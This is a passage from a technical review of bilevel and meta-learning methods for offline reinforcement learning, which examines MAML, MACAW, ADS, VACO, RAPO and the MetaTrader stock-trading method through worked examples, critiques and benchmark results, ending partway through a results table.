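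The alignment term also has a drawback in this example. In the first row, the inner product is $(w-1)(w-2)$, which falls from 2 at $w=0$ to zero at the training minimum. It is large far from the minimum only because both gradients are large there. The alignment term therefore slows the approach to the minimum, making the full outer gradient smaller in magnitude than the ordinary gradient of $-2$.

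### MAML: preparing a model to learn quickly

The method became well known through model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML for models that must learn a new task from a few examples. During training, MAML takes a trial step on a few examples from one task and evaluates the result on other examples from the same task. After training, the same kind of step adapts the model to each new task.

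In one test, each task was a sine wave with its own height and offset, and the inner update was one step of plain gradient descent on 10 points from the wave, with a learning rate of 0.01. In another test, the model had to tell apart five unfamiliar kinds of image after seeing one example of each. It was right 48.7% of the time with the full outer gradient and 48.1% with the first-order approximation, a difference well within the margin of error. Finn and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives contribute little because networks of the type they used are almost linear over short distances.

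### Domain generalisation: judging on different conditions

A trader facing a sudden crash, however, may have no time to learn from new examples. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, adapted the update to domain generalisation, where a model must work under new conditions without further training. At each iteration, they divide the available conditions, or domains, into two groups, take the trial step on one group and judge it on the other. They also keep the training loss in the objective:

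$$L_{\text{train}}(w)+\beta\,L_{\text{held}}(w').$$

In the worked example, minimising only the first held-out loss after the trial step gives $w=2.11$, because the step would then bring the parameter back to 2. This suits MAML, which takes the step before using the model, but a model that skips the step would overshoot. Including the training loss with $\beta=1$ avoids this by moving the minimum to 1.50, about halfway between the two batches' own minima.

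Li and colleagues tested the method on 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Ordinary training on the combined data averaged 67.2% accuracy, and the bilevel method averaged 70.0%. Setting the inner rate to zero, which removes the trial step but keeps the sum of the two losses, gave 67.9%. The trial step therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 2.8-point gain, though they do not report how much results varied between runs for this test.

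They also tried replacing the inner product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which prevents large gradients from raising the alignment term. This version averaged only 68.4%, although the cosine seems a cleaner measure of agreement. The benefit of the trial step may therefore not come from the gradients' direction alone.

The method also helped in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained policies to balance poles of six lengths and tested them on three others. Out of a maximum score of 200, ordinary training on all six lengths averaged 97 and varied greatly between runs, while the bilevel method averaged 165. Each trial policy in this test collected new experience in the environments used to judge it. An offline agent cannot collect new experience, so it must judge the trial policy on recorded data.

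### Why the choice of pairs reverses the effect

MAML judges a trial step on the same task, and Li and colleagues judge it on different domains. This changes what the alignment term favours. Suppose there are $N$ subsets of data whose gradients have mean $\bar g$, and let $V$ be their average squared distance from that mean, so that $V$ measures disagreement. The average inner product is then

$$\|\bar g\|^2+V\ \text{ for pairs from the same subset,}\qquad \|\bar g\|^2-\frac{V}{N-1}\ \text{ for pairs from different subsets.}$$

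For example, the losses $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2/2$ have gradients of $-1$ and $+1$ at $w=0$. A trial step of 0.1 towards the first minimum lowers the first loss from 0.5 to 0.405 and raises the second from 0.5 to 0.605. The step would pass a test on more data from the first subset but fail one on data from the second.

Testing within a subset therefore favours parameters from which different subsets move the model in different directions. This is useful for MAML, which Finn and colleagues describe as aiming to make the parameters sensitive to changes in the task. A model that won't adapt before use instead needs parameters from which the subsets move it in similar directions, and testing across subsets favours these.

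The preference for agreement weakens quickly as $N$ grows. The disagreement $V$ has weight $1/2$ in the average inner product with three subsets, $1/5$ with six, and $1/99$ with 100. The other term, $\|\bar g\|^2$, depends only on the average loss, so it does not measure agreement, and it does not move that loss's minimum. Repeatedly drawing random pairs from a large collection therefore does little to favor parameters that suit every subset. The image test had only three training styles, so its result may not carry over to a method that uses hundreds of subsets.

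Gradients from different domains can also become less aligned during ordinary training. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tracked the cosine between these gradients on several datasets. Ordinary training often lowered the cosine, while Fish, a method designed to keep the gradients aligned, raised it or held it steady. At the end of training, the cosine was higher with Fish on every dataset.

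### MACAW: the same idea with recorded data

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, introduced MACAW, which applies MAML to offline reinforcement learning. The agent trains on recorded data from several tasks, such as running at different speeds, then adapts to a new task from a small recorded sample. For each training task, MACAW draws two disjoint batches, takes a trial step on one and evaluates the result on the other. Using separate batches makes the model less likely to memorise the data in the trial step.

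MACAW's critic learns, without bootstrapping, to predict the sum of rewards that followed each recorded state. Mitchell and colleagues chose this because a TD target carries information about a reward back only one time step per update, so a single trial step cannot adjust the critic's predictions for rewards many time steps away. TD updates can also be unstable, which is a greater problem when one optimisation runs inside another.

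The actor learns to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. If $R$ is the recorded return, $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction and $T$ is a temperature, the weight is $\exp((R-V(s))/T)$. At $T=1$, an action whose return was 1 above the prediction gets a weight of 2.7, and one whose return was 1 below gets 0.37. During the inner step, the actor also learns to predict the advantage $R-V(s)$. Without this second objective, a small error on a heavily weighted action can produce the same gradient as a large error on a lightly weighted one, so the trial step loses information about which task the data came from.

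Mitchell and colleagues also tested MACAW beyond its training range, training a simulated robot to run at target speeds from 0 to 2 and testing it at speeds from 2 to 3. After adapting to a small recorded sample from the new task, MACAW had an average return of −323, compared with −553 for PEARL, an earlier method that infers the task from data. After 200,000 further steps of experience, MACAW reached −272 and PEARL −534. MACAW was therefore already ahead before it collected any new experience, though not before it had seen data from the new task.

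### MetaTrader's first stage

MetaTrader combines judging across different subsets, as in domain generalisation, with a second stage much like MACAW. In the first stage, the data consist of 216 time slices, each in its recorded form and three altered forms, for up to 864 subsets. Yuan and colleagues repeat the following update:

1. Draw 32 subsets at random and a batch of 32 samples from each.
2. For each batch $B_j$, take a trial step on both critics, using the ordinary TD target. This gives the temporary critics $\phi_1^{(j)}$ and $\phi_2^{(j)}$.
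3. Take a trial step on the actor, with the temporary critic $\phi_1^{(j)}$ valuing its actions. This gives the temporary actor $\theta^{(j)}$.
4. Judge the temporary critics on the batches with the worst-case target, and use the resulting gradients to update the real critics.
5. Judge the temporary actors on the batches, and update the real actor.

In symbols, the outer step for each critic $k$ is

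$$\phi_k\leftarrow\phi_k-\eta_2\sum_i\sum_j\nabla_{\phi_k}L_Q^{\text{worst}}\big(B_i;\phi_k^{(j)}\big),$$

where $\eta_2$ is the outer learning rate. The actor's update has the same form:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha_2\sum_i\sum_j\nabla_\theta L_\pi\big(B_i;\theta^{(j)},\phi_1^{(j)}\big).$$

The actor's loss $L_\pi$ measures how far the policy is from one that prefers actions with high Q-values. Yuan and colleagues say the outer step uses second-order derivatives, so it includes the Hessian factor. No gradient passes through the TD targets, and the target networks stay fixed during the trial step.

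The critic's inner and outer steps use different targets, so they can conflict even on identical data. In the earlier four-target example, the trial step would raise the critic's estimate towards the ordinary target, which would increase the outer loss. The two steps move the estimate in the same direction when it is above both targets or below both. If the critic strongly overestimates a value, for instance, both steps lower the estimate.

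The actor's test is also only partly independent of its trial step. The update tests each temporary actor on market states from another subset, but it values the actor's orders with the temporary critic from the actor's own subset. If that critic overrates an order, the error affects both the trial step and the test. Using another subset's temporary critic would remove only a small part of the problem, because all the temporary critics start from the same real critic.

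"Different subsets" can still share trading days. Without overlap, 216 slices of 64 days would need 13,824 trading days, but the Chinese training data cover only 1,936, so neighbouring slices must share many days. A recorded slice and its reversed copy also count as different subsets, although they contain the same prices.

### Pairs of a subset with itself

Yuan and colleagues write that they judge the temporary parameters on distinct subsets. However, the double sum in their algorithm does not require $i\ne j$, so as printed, 32 of its $32\times32=1{,}024$ pairs judge a trial step on the same batch that produced it. They may simply have left the condition out of the formula.

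Although these pairs make up only 3% of the total, they could reverse the effect on disagreement. The formulas above apply most directly to the actor, whose inner and outer losses are nearly the same. With 864 subsets and distinct pairs only, the weight on the disagreement $V$ is $-1/863$, or about $-0.001$. Including the self-pairs changes it to

$$\frac1{32}-\frac{31}{32}\times\frac1{863}\approx+0.030.$$

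The alignment term would then slightly favour disagreement between subsets, the opposite of what the first stage is meant to achieve. Random noise in the batches would make this worse, because a self-pair uses the same batch twice and so counts its noise as agreement. Excluding the self-pairs would restore the intended sign, but the term's weight would remain very small. Using fewer, more distinct subsets would strengthen the term more.

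### MetaTrader's second stage

The second stage uses only recorded data from the most recent year. For each of 32 sampled subsets, the algorithm draws two disjoint batches, takes the trial step on one and evaluates it on the other. It never compares subsets with each other. Both critic steps use the ordinary target.

This procedure follows MACAW almost line by line, except that MetaTrader uses SAC's losses and bootstrapped targets, so Mitchell and colleagues' concern about bootstrapping applies. One trial step can teach the critic about the next day's return, but its information about later returns comes from the target networks, which still reflect earlier training.

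Yuan and colleagues compare this stage to MAML and say it helps the model adapt to recent market conditions. By the formulas above, judging within a subset favours sensitivity to differences between periods. That could help a trader who retrains the model regularly, as Yuan and colleagues do in one test. In their standard test, they use the trained model for three years without updating it, so this sensitivity has no obvious use there.

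### How much an inner rate of 0.00001 can do

MetaTrader's inner learning rate is 0.00001 for both the critics and the actor, a tenth of its outer rate of 0.0001. MACAW starts its inner rates at 0.001 and adjusts them during training, while its outer rates are 0.00001 for the critic and 0.0001 for the actor. The critic's trial step in MACAW therefore starts with a rate 100 times the outer one.

Under plain gradient descent, such a small trial step has almost no effect. The table repeats the first case of the worked example using MetaTrader's learning rate.

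| | $a=0.1$ | $a=0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss before the trial step | 2 | 2 |
| Held-out loss after the trial step | 1.805 | 1.99998 |
| Ordinary held-out gradient | −2 | −2 |
| Full outer gradient | −1.71 | −1.99997 |

With the smaller rate, the outer gradient differs from the ordinary one by 0.0015%, compared with 14.5% at $a=0.1$. A real network could have larger gradients and sharper curvature, but for a trial step to lower the held-out loss by 0.01, the inner product of the two gradients would have to be about 1,000, as it would be if they were perfectly aligned and each had a length of about 32. For the Hessian factor to change the gradient by 10% in some direction, the training loss would need a second derivative of 10,000 in that direction.

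If these conditions don't hold, the first stage is practically the same as ordinary training on recorded and altered data with worst-case targets, and the second is ordinary finetuning. The improvement that Yuan and colleagues measured from bilevel finetuning would then need another explanation, such as a difference in the size of the real updates.

One result suggests that even a small trial step can help. In Li and colleagues' image test, which used stochastic gradient descent with an inner rate of 0.0005, removing the trial step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. That rate is small, but it is still 50 times MetaTrader's.

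Yuan and colleagues do not name their optimiser, and an adaptive one could greatly change the effective inner rate. Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If that size is 0.0001, an inner rate of 0.00001 becomes an effective rate of 0.1, the same as in the worked example.

For a network with a million such parameters, the full gradient has length 0.1. If the training and held-out gradients are identical, a plain trial step lowers the held-out loss by about $0.00001\times0.1^2=10^{-7}$. The adaptive step moves every parameter by 0.00001 and lowers the loss by about 0.001, which is 10,000 times as much.

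This works only if the inner step is adaptive. Finn and colleagues used Adam for the outer step of their sine-wave test but plain gradient descent for the inner step. Adam there rescales the whole outer gradient, so the alignment term stays just as small relative to the ordinary part.

The choice of optimiser also affects the outer step. The printed formula sums the gradients of all 1,024 pairs instead of averaging them. Under plain gradient descent, this would make the effective outer rate $1{,}024\times0.0001\approx0.1$, about 10,000 times the inner rate. Adam would largely cancel the factor of 1,024, because it divides the summed gradient by its typical size. The printed learning rates therefore seem more plausible with an adaptive optimiser, at least for the outer step.

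### From held-out subsets to a new market

A well-chosen inner rate would make the trial step a stronger test, but the test would still cover only conditions represented in the training data. The 2024 survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* warns that a model may fail in completely new domains if its training tasks are not diverse enough.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives this limit a mathematical form. For rewards between 0 and 1, Liu bounds how far the average return in new environments can fall below the return in the training environments. One term in the bound is

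$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the training environments and the new ones. At $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of 20, when the highest possible return is 100. A divergence of 0.5 allows a drop of 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Training on more environments does not reduce this term. It also remains in Liu's bound for a bilevel method that adds random noise to its inner and outer steps. That method collects new experience as it learns, so the result does not apply directly to MetaTrader.

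Liu also analyses training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a narrower set drawn from it. Adding training tasks may not help unless enough of them resemble the test tasks, and can even worsen the bound. This complicates the survey's advice to increase diversity. Three quarters of MetaTrader's first-stage subsets are altered copies, and adding more would help only if they resembled the market the trader later faces.

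## Choosing what is held out

A bilevel update tests each trial step on a held-out batch, but drawing that batch at random makes the test easy. Suppose a tenth of the days in a trading record are crash days. A random batch of 256 days, whether used for training or held out, contains about 26 crash days, give or take 5. The trial step is therefore computed from about the same share of crash days as it is tested on. The two batches also have the same gradient on average, so a small step that lowers the loss on one will usually lower it on the other.

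Testing on a held-out batch can catch an update that fits quirks of individual records. It can show whether what was learned from calm days fails in a crash only if the held-out batch has far more crashes than the training batch.

### Searching for the hardest split

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Data Splitting*, choose the held-out data to make the test as hard as possible. Their method, ADS, solves

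$$\min_w\ \max_{\mathcal D_{\text{held}}}\ \Big[L_{\text{held}}\big(w-a\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)\big)+L_{\text{train}}(w)\Big],$$

where the held-out set contains a fixed share $\zeta$ of the dataset and the training set contains the rest. Ideally the model would do well on average over all possible splits, but holding out a tenth of a million records allows about $10^{141{,}000}$ of them. The loss on the hardest split is never below the average, so keeping it low keeps the average low too.

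To find a hard split, Wang and colleagues use the first-order expansion of the held-out loss and give each record $z$ the score

$$\ell(w;z)-a\,\nabla\ell(w;z)\cdot A,$$

where $A$ is the average gradient of the training set. A record scores highly if its loss is already large or if the trial step would make it larger. The difficulty is that $A$ depends on the split, which in turn depends on the scores. ADS therefore alternates. It starts with the gradient of one random record as $A$, moves the highest-scoring share $\zeta$ of the records into the held-out set, recalculates $A$ from the others, and repeats.

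A small example shows what the score does. Suppose five records have losses $(w-c)^2/2$, with $c$ equal to 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1.9. The current parameter is $w=0$, the inner learning rate is 0.1, and ADS holds out one record. The record at 2 has the largest loss, 2.0, compared with 1.805 for the record at −1.9. But four of the five records pull $w$ upwards, which lowers the loss on the record at 2 and raises it on the record at −1.9.

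| Starting record | First scores (2 and −1.9) | Record held out | Scores after recalculating $A$ | Held-out loss after the trial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 and 2.00 | −1.9 | 1.75 and 2.04 | 2.05 |
| −1.9 | 2.38 and 1.44 | 2 | 1.95 and 1.86 | 1.95 |

Both choices are stable, because recalculating $A$ doesn't change which record scores highest. But only the first is the hardest split, so the alternation can settle on an easier one if it starts from an unusual record. Wang and colleagues report that it typically settles within two or three rounds, and leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

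Which record ADS holds out also depends on the inner learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the gradient term would be too small to change the order, so ADS would rank records almost entirely by loss and would hold out the record at 2 from any starting point.

When outcomes are random, even a correct critic has a large loss, a problem Zhou avoids by not squaring the errors. ADS ranks records by loss, so it would rate such records as hard although the critic has nothing left to learn from them. Wang and colleagues mention the variance term that causes this but set it aside. The term should do little harm with simulated robots, whose next state follows almost exactly from the current one. With stock prices, the days ranked hardest would include many with large moves that nobody could have predicted.

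### Strata and the CQL penalty

In practice, Wang and colleagues limit how different the two sets can become:

1. They sort the recorded state-action pairs into $K$ clusters, or strata, with a Gaussian mixture model, and split every stratum in the same proportion.
2. They train the actor and the critic with the bilevel update, on batches that draw from each stratum in proportion to its size.
3. At regular intervals, they take a large batch from each stratum, rank its records by score, and return the highest-scoring share $\zeta$ to the held-out set and the others to the training set.

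ADS uses strata because bilevel methods have tended to work only when the training and held-out data are similar. The strata partly conflict with the aim of finding the largest possible shift. If crash days formed one stratum, ADS could hold out the hardest crashes but would have to leave most crash days in the training set. It therefore tests the model on difficult cases of familiar situations more than on unfamiliar ones.

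*Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) uses a similar safeguard in supervised learning. One network learns to hold out examples on which the error is high, while another learns to weight the training examples so that this error falls. Penalties keep the size of the held-out set and its mix of labels close to chosen levels. Without them, the first network could hold out every example of one label, and no weighting of the remaining examples would teach the model that label.

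ADS has no way to tell which unrecorded actions are too unfamiliar for the critic to judge, so Wang and colleagues keep some of CQL's pessimism. When they add ADS to CQL, the loss becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{ADS}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{CQL}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the estimated values of the policy's action and the recorded behaviour. If the gaps range from 0 to 4, a gap of 1 gives CQL's loss a weight of 0.25. As printed, the formula can give weights above 1. If the gaps range from 1 to 5, the largest gets a weight of 1.25, and the ADS loss gets −0.25. Subtracting $\varepsilon_{\min}$ in the numerator would fix this.

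The mixing complicates the comparison with plain CQL, because it weakens CQL's penalty wherever $\lambda$ is below 1. Any improvement could come from the bilevel update, the choice of split or the milder penalty.

### A bound with an unmeasurable term

Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on the model's error under new conditions. Let $e(f)$ be the share of records on which the loss of model $f$ exceeds a threshold, and let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that training on the training set can produce. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

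$$e_{\text{new}}(f)\le e_{\text{held}}(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}e_{\text{held}}(f')+C_R+C_{\text{gap}}.$$

Training lowers the first term, and choosing a hard split raises the second, which the bound subtracts. $C_R$ covers the flexibility of the model class and sampling error. The sampling part is small, about 0.026 for a million records with $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

The last term describes the gap between the old conditions and the new ones:

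$$C_{\text{gap}}=\max_{f'\in\mathcal F}e_{\text{new}}(f')+\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\big[e_{\text{new}}(f')+e_{\text{old}}(f')\big].$$

Nobody can measure this term without data from the new conditions, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant. But the term also makes the bound almost uninformative. Its first part is the highest error that any model in $\mathcal F$, which includes $f$, makes under the new conditions. The other terms on the right-hand side add up to zero or more, so the inequality would hold even without the theorem. For a given split, training cannot lower the bound below the error of the worst model in $\mathcal F$, so the evidence for ADS has to come from experiments.

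### Results on simulated robots

Wang and colleagues tested ADS by adding it to CQL, TD3+BC and MCQ on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with five runs per task. MCQ gives unrecorded actions milder artificial values than CQL does. The largest locomotion gains were on the hopping robot. On data from a partly trained policy (hopper-medium), ADS raised CQL's score from 59.1 to 101.0. On the data collected while training such a policy (hopper-medium-replay), it raised TD3+BC's score from 67.3 to 100.3 and reduced the standard deviation from 13.2 to 2.2.

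Some scores got worse. MCQ's score fell from 114.2 to 108.3 on walker2d-medium-expert, where half of the data come from an expert. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, CQL's score fell from 59.0 to 30.0 on antmaze-medium-play and from 16.4 to 10.0 on antmaze-large-play.

CQL's average over the six mazes still rose from 36.3 to 48.8, but nearly all of that gain came from antmaze-umaze-diverse, where the score went from 10.2 to 82.0. The 10.2 baseline looks far too low, because *Value-Aligned Behavior Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning via Bi-Level Optimization* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists 84.0 for plain CQL on the same task. Without this maze, the average rises from 41.6 to 42.2.

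To isolate the effect of the adversarial choice, Wang and colleagues replaced it with random splits and left the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives averages over the nine locomotion datasets.

| Base method | Alone | With random splits | With adversarial splits | Share of the gain that random splits achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 80.4 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 66% |
| TD3+BC | 75.7 | 80.4 | 85.6 | 47% |
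| MCQ | 84.8 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 25% |

On hopper-medium, CQL scored 91.3 with random splits, which is 77% of the way from 59.1 to 101.0. That part of the gain may not all come from the bilevel step, because the version with random splits also keeps the strata and the milder CQL penalty. Testing those two changes without the trial step would show how much the bilevel step contributes.

The evidence for the adversarial choice is more consistent. This choice beat random splits in all 27 combinations of method and dataset, though often by only two or three points. It also made some results much steadier, including those of TD3+BC on hopper-medium-replay, where the standard deviation was 15.5 with random splits.

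Wang and colleagues also compared Q-values on data that an online SAC agent had collected with the running robot. During training, CQL's estimates moved closer to the online agent's with ADS and further away without it. This suggests that ADS reduces excessive pessimism about unrecorded actions, although the reference values were another network's estimates rather than actual returns.

### How much to hold out

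In tests of MCQ with ADS on hopper-medium, the score fell as the held-out set grew (larger $\zeta$). Wang and colleagues attribute this to having too little data left for a good trial step. The bound does not predict the drop, because its sampling term shrinks as $\zeta$ grows. Using no strata also lowered the score, as did using too many. The tests varied one setting at a time on a single dataset, so the best values may differ for other datasets or combinations of settings.

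*How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (2020) describes the same drawback in methods that adapt to new tasks, where neither the trial step nor its test can use all the data. It compares splitting the data with using all of it for both, and shows that the split is necessary in general because, with it, the expected training objective equals the loss on a new task. ADS wastes less data than a permanent split because records move between the two sets and both sets contribute to the outer step.

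### Judging by a value function

The outer level can also use a different criterion instead of different data. VACO, by Jiang and colleagues, first trains a value function with IQL's procedure and then keeps it fixed. At the inner level, the policy learns to copy recorded actions, with each record weighted by a scoring network. The outer level adjusts the scoring network so that the resulting policy chooses actions with high Q-values.

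A record's weight again depends on gradient alignment. It rises if copying the record's action would move the policy towards higher Q-values. For example, if the policy's current action is 0 and the Q-value increases with the action, VACO gives more weight to a record with an action of 1 and less to one with an action of −1.

VACO uses the same batch at both levels, so it doesn't test whether what the policy learns from that batch carries over to other records. It also can't correct the value function, so if the function overrates a recorded action, the scoring network gives that action more weight. The damage is limited because the policy only copies recorded actions, for which value estimates are most reliable.

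On 12 locomotion datasets, VACO averaged 95.4, and the best of the other methods with results on all 12 averaged 87.4. On the nine datasets without pure expert data, its lead over the best other method was much smaller, 90.9 to 90.1. On almost every dataset, two fixed weighting rules based on Q-values improved plain copying less than VACO did, so learning the weights seems to help.

### Judging by returns in other environments

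A more direct test is to run the policy under changed conditions. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an online agent. The agent trains in one simulated environment, and the outer level receives only the agent's average return across 25 validation environments, where two physical properties, such as mass and friction, range from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values.

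The outer level adjusts the reward used in training by adding a weighted sum of the state and action variables. In each generation, an evolutionary search proposes 60 sets of weights, trains a policy with each, and uses the validation returns to propose better weights. The policy with the highest return becomes the starting point for the next generation. The table shows average returns in 100 new environments from the same range. Domain randomisation, the main competing method, trains directly in the training environment and all 25 validation levels.

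| Task | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopping robot | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Running robot | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Reward shaping outperformed ordinary training on every task, but the shaped reward may not be the reason. A full search of 100 generations trains 6,000 policies over about 490 million steps, compared with 30 million for ordinary training. The search also repeatedly keeps the policy that does best in validation, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the reward. Returns also dropped sharply when both physical properties went far beyond the validation range.

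This test requires trying a policy in other environments, which isn't possible for an offline robot. It is possible for a small trader, because the partial-offline setting lets a designer replay any policy through any price history. The outer level could hold out whole market periods, recorded or altered, and judge a policy by its profit in them. This would avoid a weakness of MetaTrader's actor update, in which errors in the temporary critic affect both the trial step and its test.

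### Separate tests for two roles

*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) uses a trial step to tune only one or two numbers. In TD3+BC, a coefficient sets how closely the actor must copy recorded actions. The same actor decides what the agent does and supplies the next actions in the critic's TD targets, although the best degree of caution may differ between these roles. The paper's method, RAPO, trains a separate actor for each role. It takes a trial step with each actor on one batch, then adjusts that actor's coefficient using an independent random batch.

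For the actor that controls the agent, the test estimates how much the trial step raises the Q-value, then subtracts a deduction for curvature. Suppose the step moves a single action variable by 0.5, and the slope of the Q-value falls from 2 to 1. The initial slope gives a gain of $2\times0.5=1$. The deduction is half the change in slope times the distance, or 0.25, so the score is 0.75. RAPO makes the same deduction if the slope rises to 3, so it lowers the score wherever the critic's slope changes quickly.

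For the actor that supplies next actions, the test measures how much the trial step changes the TD targets. It uses the root mean square, so increases in some targets don't cancel decreases in others. Because this criterion concerns the stability of bootstrapping and not a change in the environment, a random held-out batch is less of a drawback here than it would be for MetaTrader.

Adding RAPO to TD3+BC raised its average score from 80.8 to 91.7 on nine locomotion tasks and from 31.7 to 70.0 on six mazes. IQL, which doesn't use its actor in the targets, gained less, from 78.6 to 81.2 on locomotion and from 55.4 to 62.1 on the mazes. Over all 15 tasks, TD3+BC with RAPO averaged 83.0. Removing the curvature deduction lowered that average to 79.4, and fixing the coefficient of the second actor lowered it to 75.9.

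Some of RAPO's advantage comes from tuning. Cho and colleagues tried three learning rates for the coefficients on each task and kept the one with the best final score. With a rate of 0.0003 on every task, the overall average is 78.1, and the lead over the best rival shrinks from 5.4 points to 0.5. On hopper-medium-expert, changing only this rate raised the score from 45.4 to 111.0.

### Do the gains survive equal tuning?

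In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine supervised learning methods on seven image datasets, testing each model on a domain it had not seen in training. They gave every method the same network, the same image augmentations and 20 random hyperparameter settings, and repeated the whole study three times.

Ordinary training on the combined data averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the bilevel method of Li and colleagues averaged 66.8%. On the images Li and colleagues had used, ordinary training scored 85.7% and the bilevel method 84.8%. A larger network, stronger image alterations and careful tuning had raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 18.5 points since the original experiment, far more than the 2.8 points Li and colleagues gained from their method.

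In an expanded version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tested 14 methods. None beat ordinary training by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. They point out that many of the methods can be reduced to ordinary training, for example by setting the weight of an extra term to zero, so similar scores are not surprising.

Later methods have scored much higher on these image collections, but Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trace much of that success to the pretrained models the methods start from. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, they divided the test images by how well the pretrained model already matched each image to its correct label. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but all methods did poorly on the others, where the newest were no better than a combination of older ones.

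Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem with tuning. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, note that many researchers choose hyperparameters by running policies in the test environment, often without reporting how many they tried. The number of evaluations allowed can change how algorithms rank. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), two algorithms swap places once the limit reaches eight. When Jackson and colleagues gave ten established algorithms fixed hyperparameter ranges and the same limited number of test episodes, none did well on all nine datasets.

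Baseline scores also vary by amounts comparable to the reported gains. Wang and colleagues report an average of 75.7 for TD3+BC on the nine locomotion datasets. Cho and colleagues, who gave TD3+BC the same larger, normalised critic as their own method, report 80.8. The 5.1-point difference is about half of what ADS added to TD3+BC.

The objection therefore applies to claims that ADS, VACO or RAPO beats simpler methods. Jackson and colleagues did not include any of the three in their comparison. Some differences can remain when methods are tuned equally, however. Under Jackson and colleagues' protocol, a new combination of two existing methods outperformed one of them on six of nine datasets and the other on seven. The objection has less force against the finding that adversarial splits beat random ones, because both versions used the same base method and code, though Wang and colleagues may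 have tuned the settings for the adversarial version.

The evidence from image classification applies most directly to MetaTrader, whose first stage trains on some market conditions so that the policy will work in others. That stage uses almost the same update that failed to beat ordinary training on images. A convincing test would compare it with ordinary training given the same altered data, networks and amount of tuning. The evidence applies less directly to the D4RL scores, which come from the same simulators that produced the data. Those scores mainly test how a method handles unrecorded actions, a problem that the image classifiers did not have.

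## The combined method tested on stock trading

MetaTrader's trading tests are the most direct evidence of how well worst-case targets and bilevel updates work together. MetaTrader earned more than every competing method on both Chinese and American stocks. The reasons for its success are less clear, because about half of its lead over the best competitor remains when the altered data is removed, and Yuan and colleagues never tested the first training stage without its bilevel update.

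### Stocks, dates and measures

The Chinese test uses 88 stocks from the CSI-300 index, and the American test uses 86 from the NASDAQ-100. Yuan and colleagues trained on prices from January 2011 to December 2018, finetuned on 2018 alone, and tested from April 2019 to April 2022. They included transaction costs and assumed that every order executes at the day's closing price.

Cumulative return is the portfolio's final value divided by its starting value, minus 1, so a return of 1.44 turns 100 into 244. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a peak. A portfolio that rises from 100 to 150, falls to 120 and then reaches 180 has a maximum drawdown of 20%. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, here set to zero, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

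The Sharpe ratio formula in the paper's supplement has the cumulative return in the numerator, but the reported ratios seem to use the average daily return, scaled to a year, as is usual. AutoFormer, a forecasting model, lost 8% on the Chinese stocks but has a reported Sharpe ratio of 0.02, and the printed formula cannot give a positive ratio for a loss. The average daily return can be positive even when the portfolio loses money. For example, a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 9.5% averages +0.25% a day but leaves the portfolio 0.45% lower.

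The best competing reinforcement learning method is StockFormer (Gao, Wang and Yang, 2023). Three networks learn to summarise the relations between stocks, their likely next-day returns and their likely returns over the next five days. SAC then learns to trade from these summaries. All three authors also worked on MetaTrader, which uses the same pretrained networks, so comparing the two mainly tests how the policy learns. Yuan and colleagues also trained CQL and IQL with MetaTrader's network architecture.

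FactorVAE (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) forecasts stock returns but does not learn to trade. It treats each stock's return as a response to a few hidden market factors. During training, one network finds the factors that best explain the returns that followed, and another learns to predict those factors from past data alone. In the comparison with MetaTrader, a fixed rule turns the forecasts into trades by buying the stock with the highest predicted five-day return and selling it five days later.

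### Results of the standard test

In the standard test, the trained models trade for three years without further updates. SARL, another reinforcement-learning method, adds predicted price movements to the agent's state.

| Method | CSI: return | Sharpe | Drawdown | NASDAQ: return | Sharpe | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| FactorVAE | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
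| CQL | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
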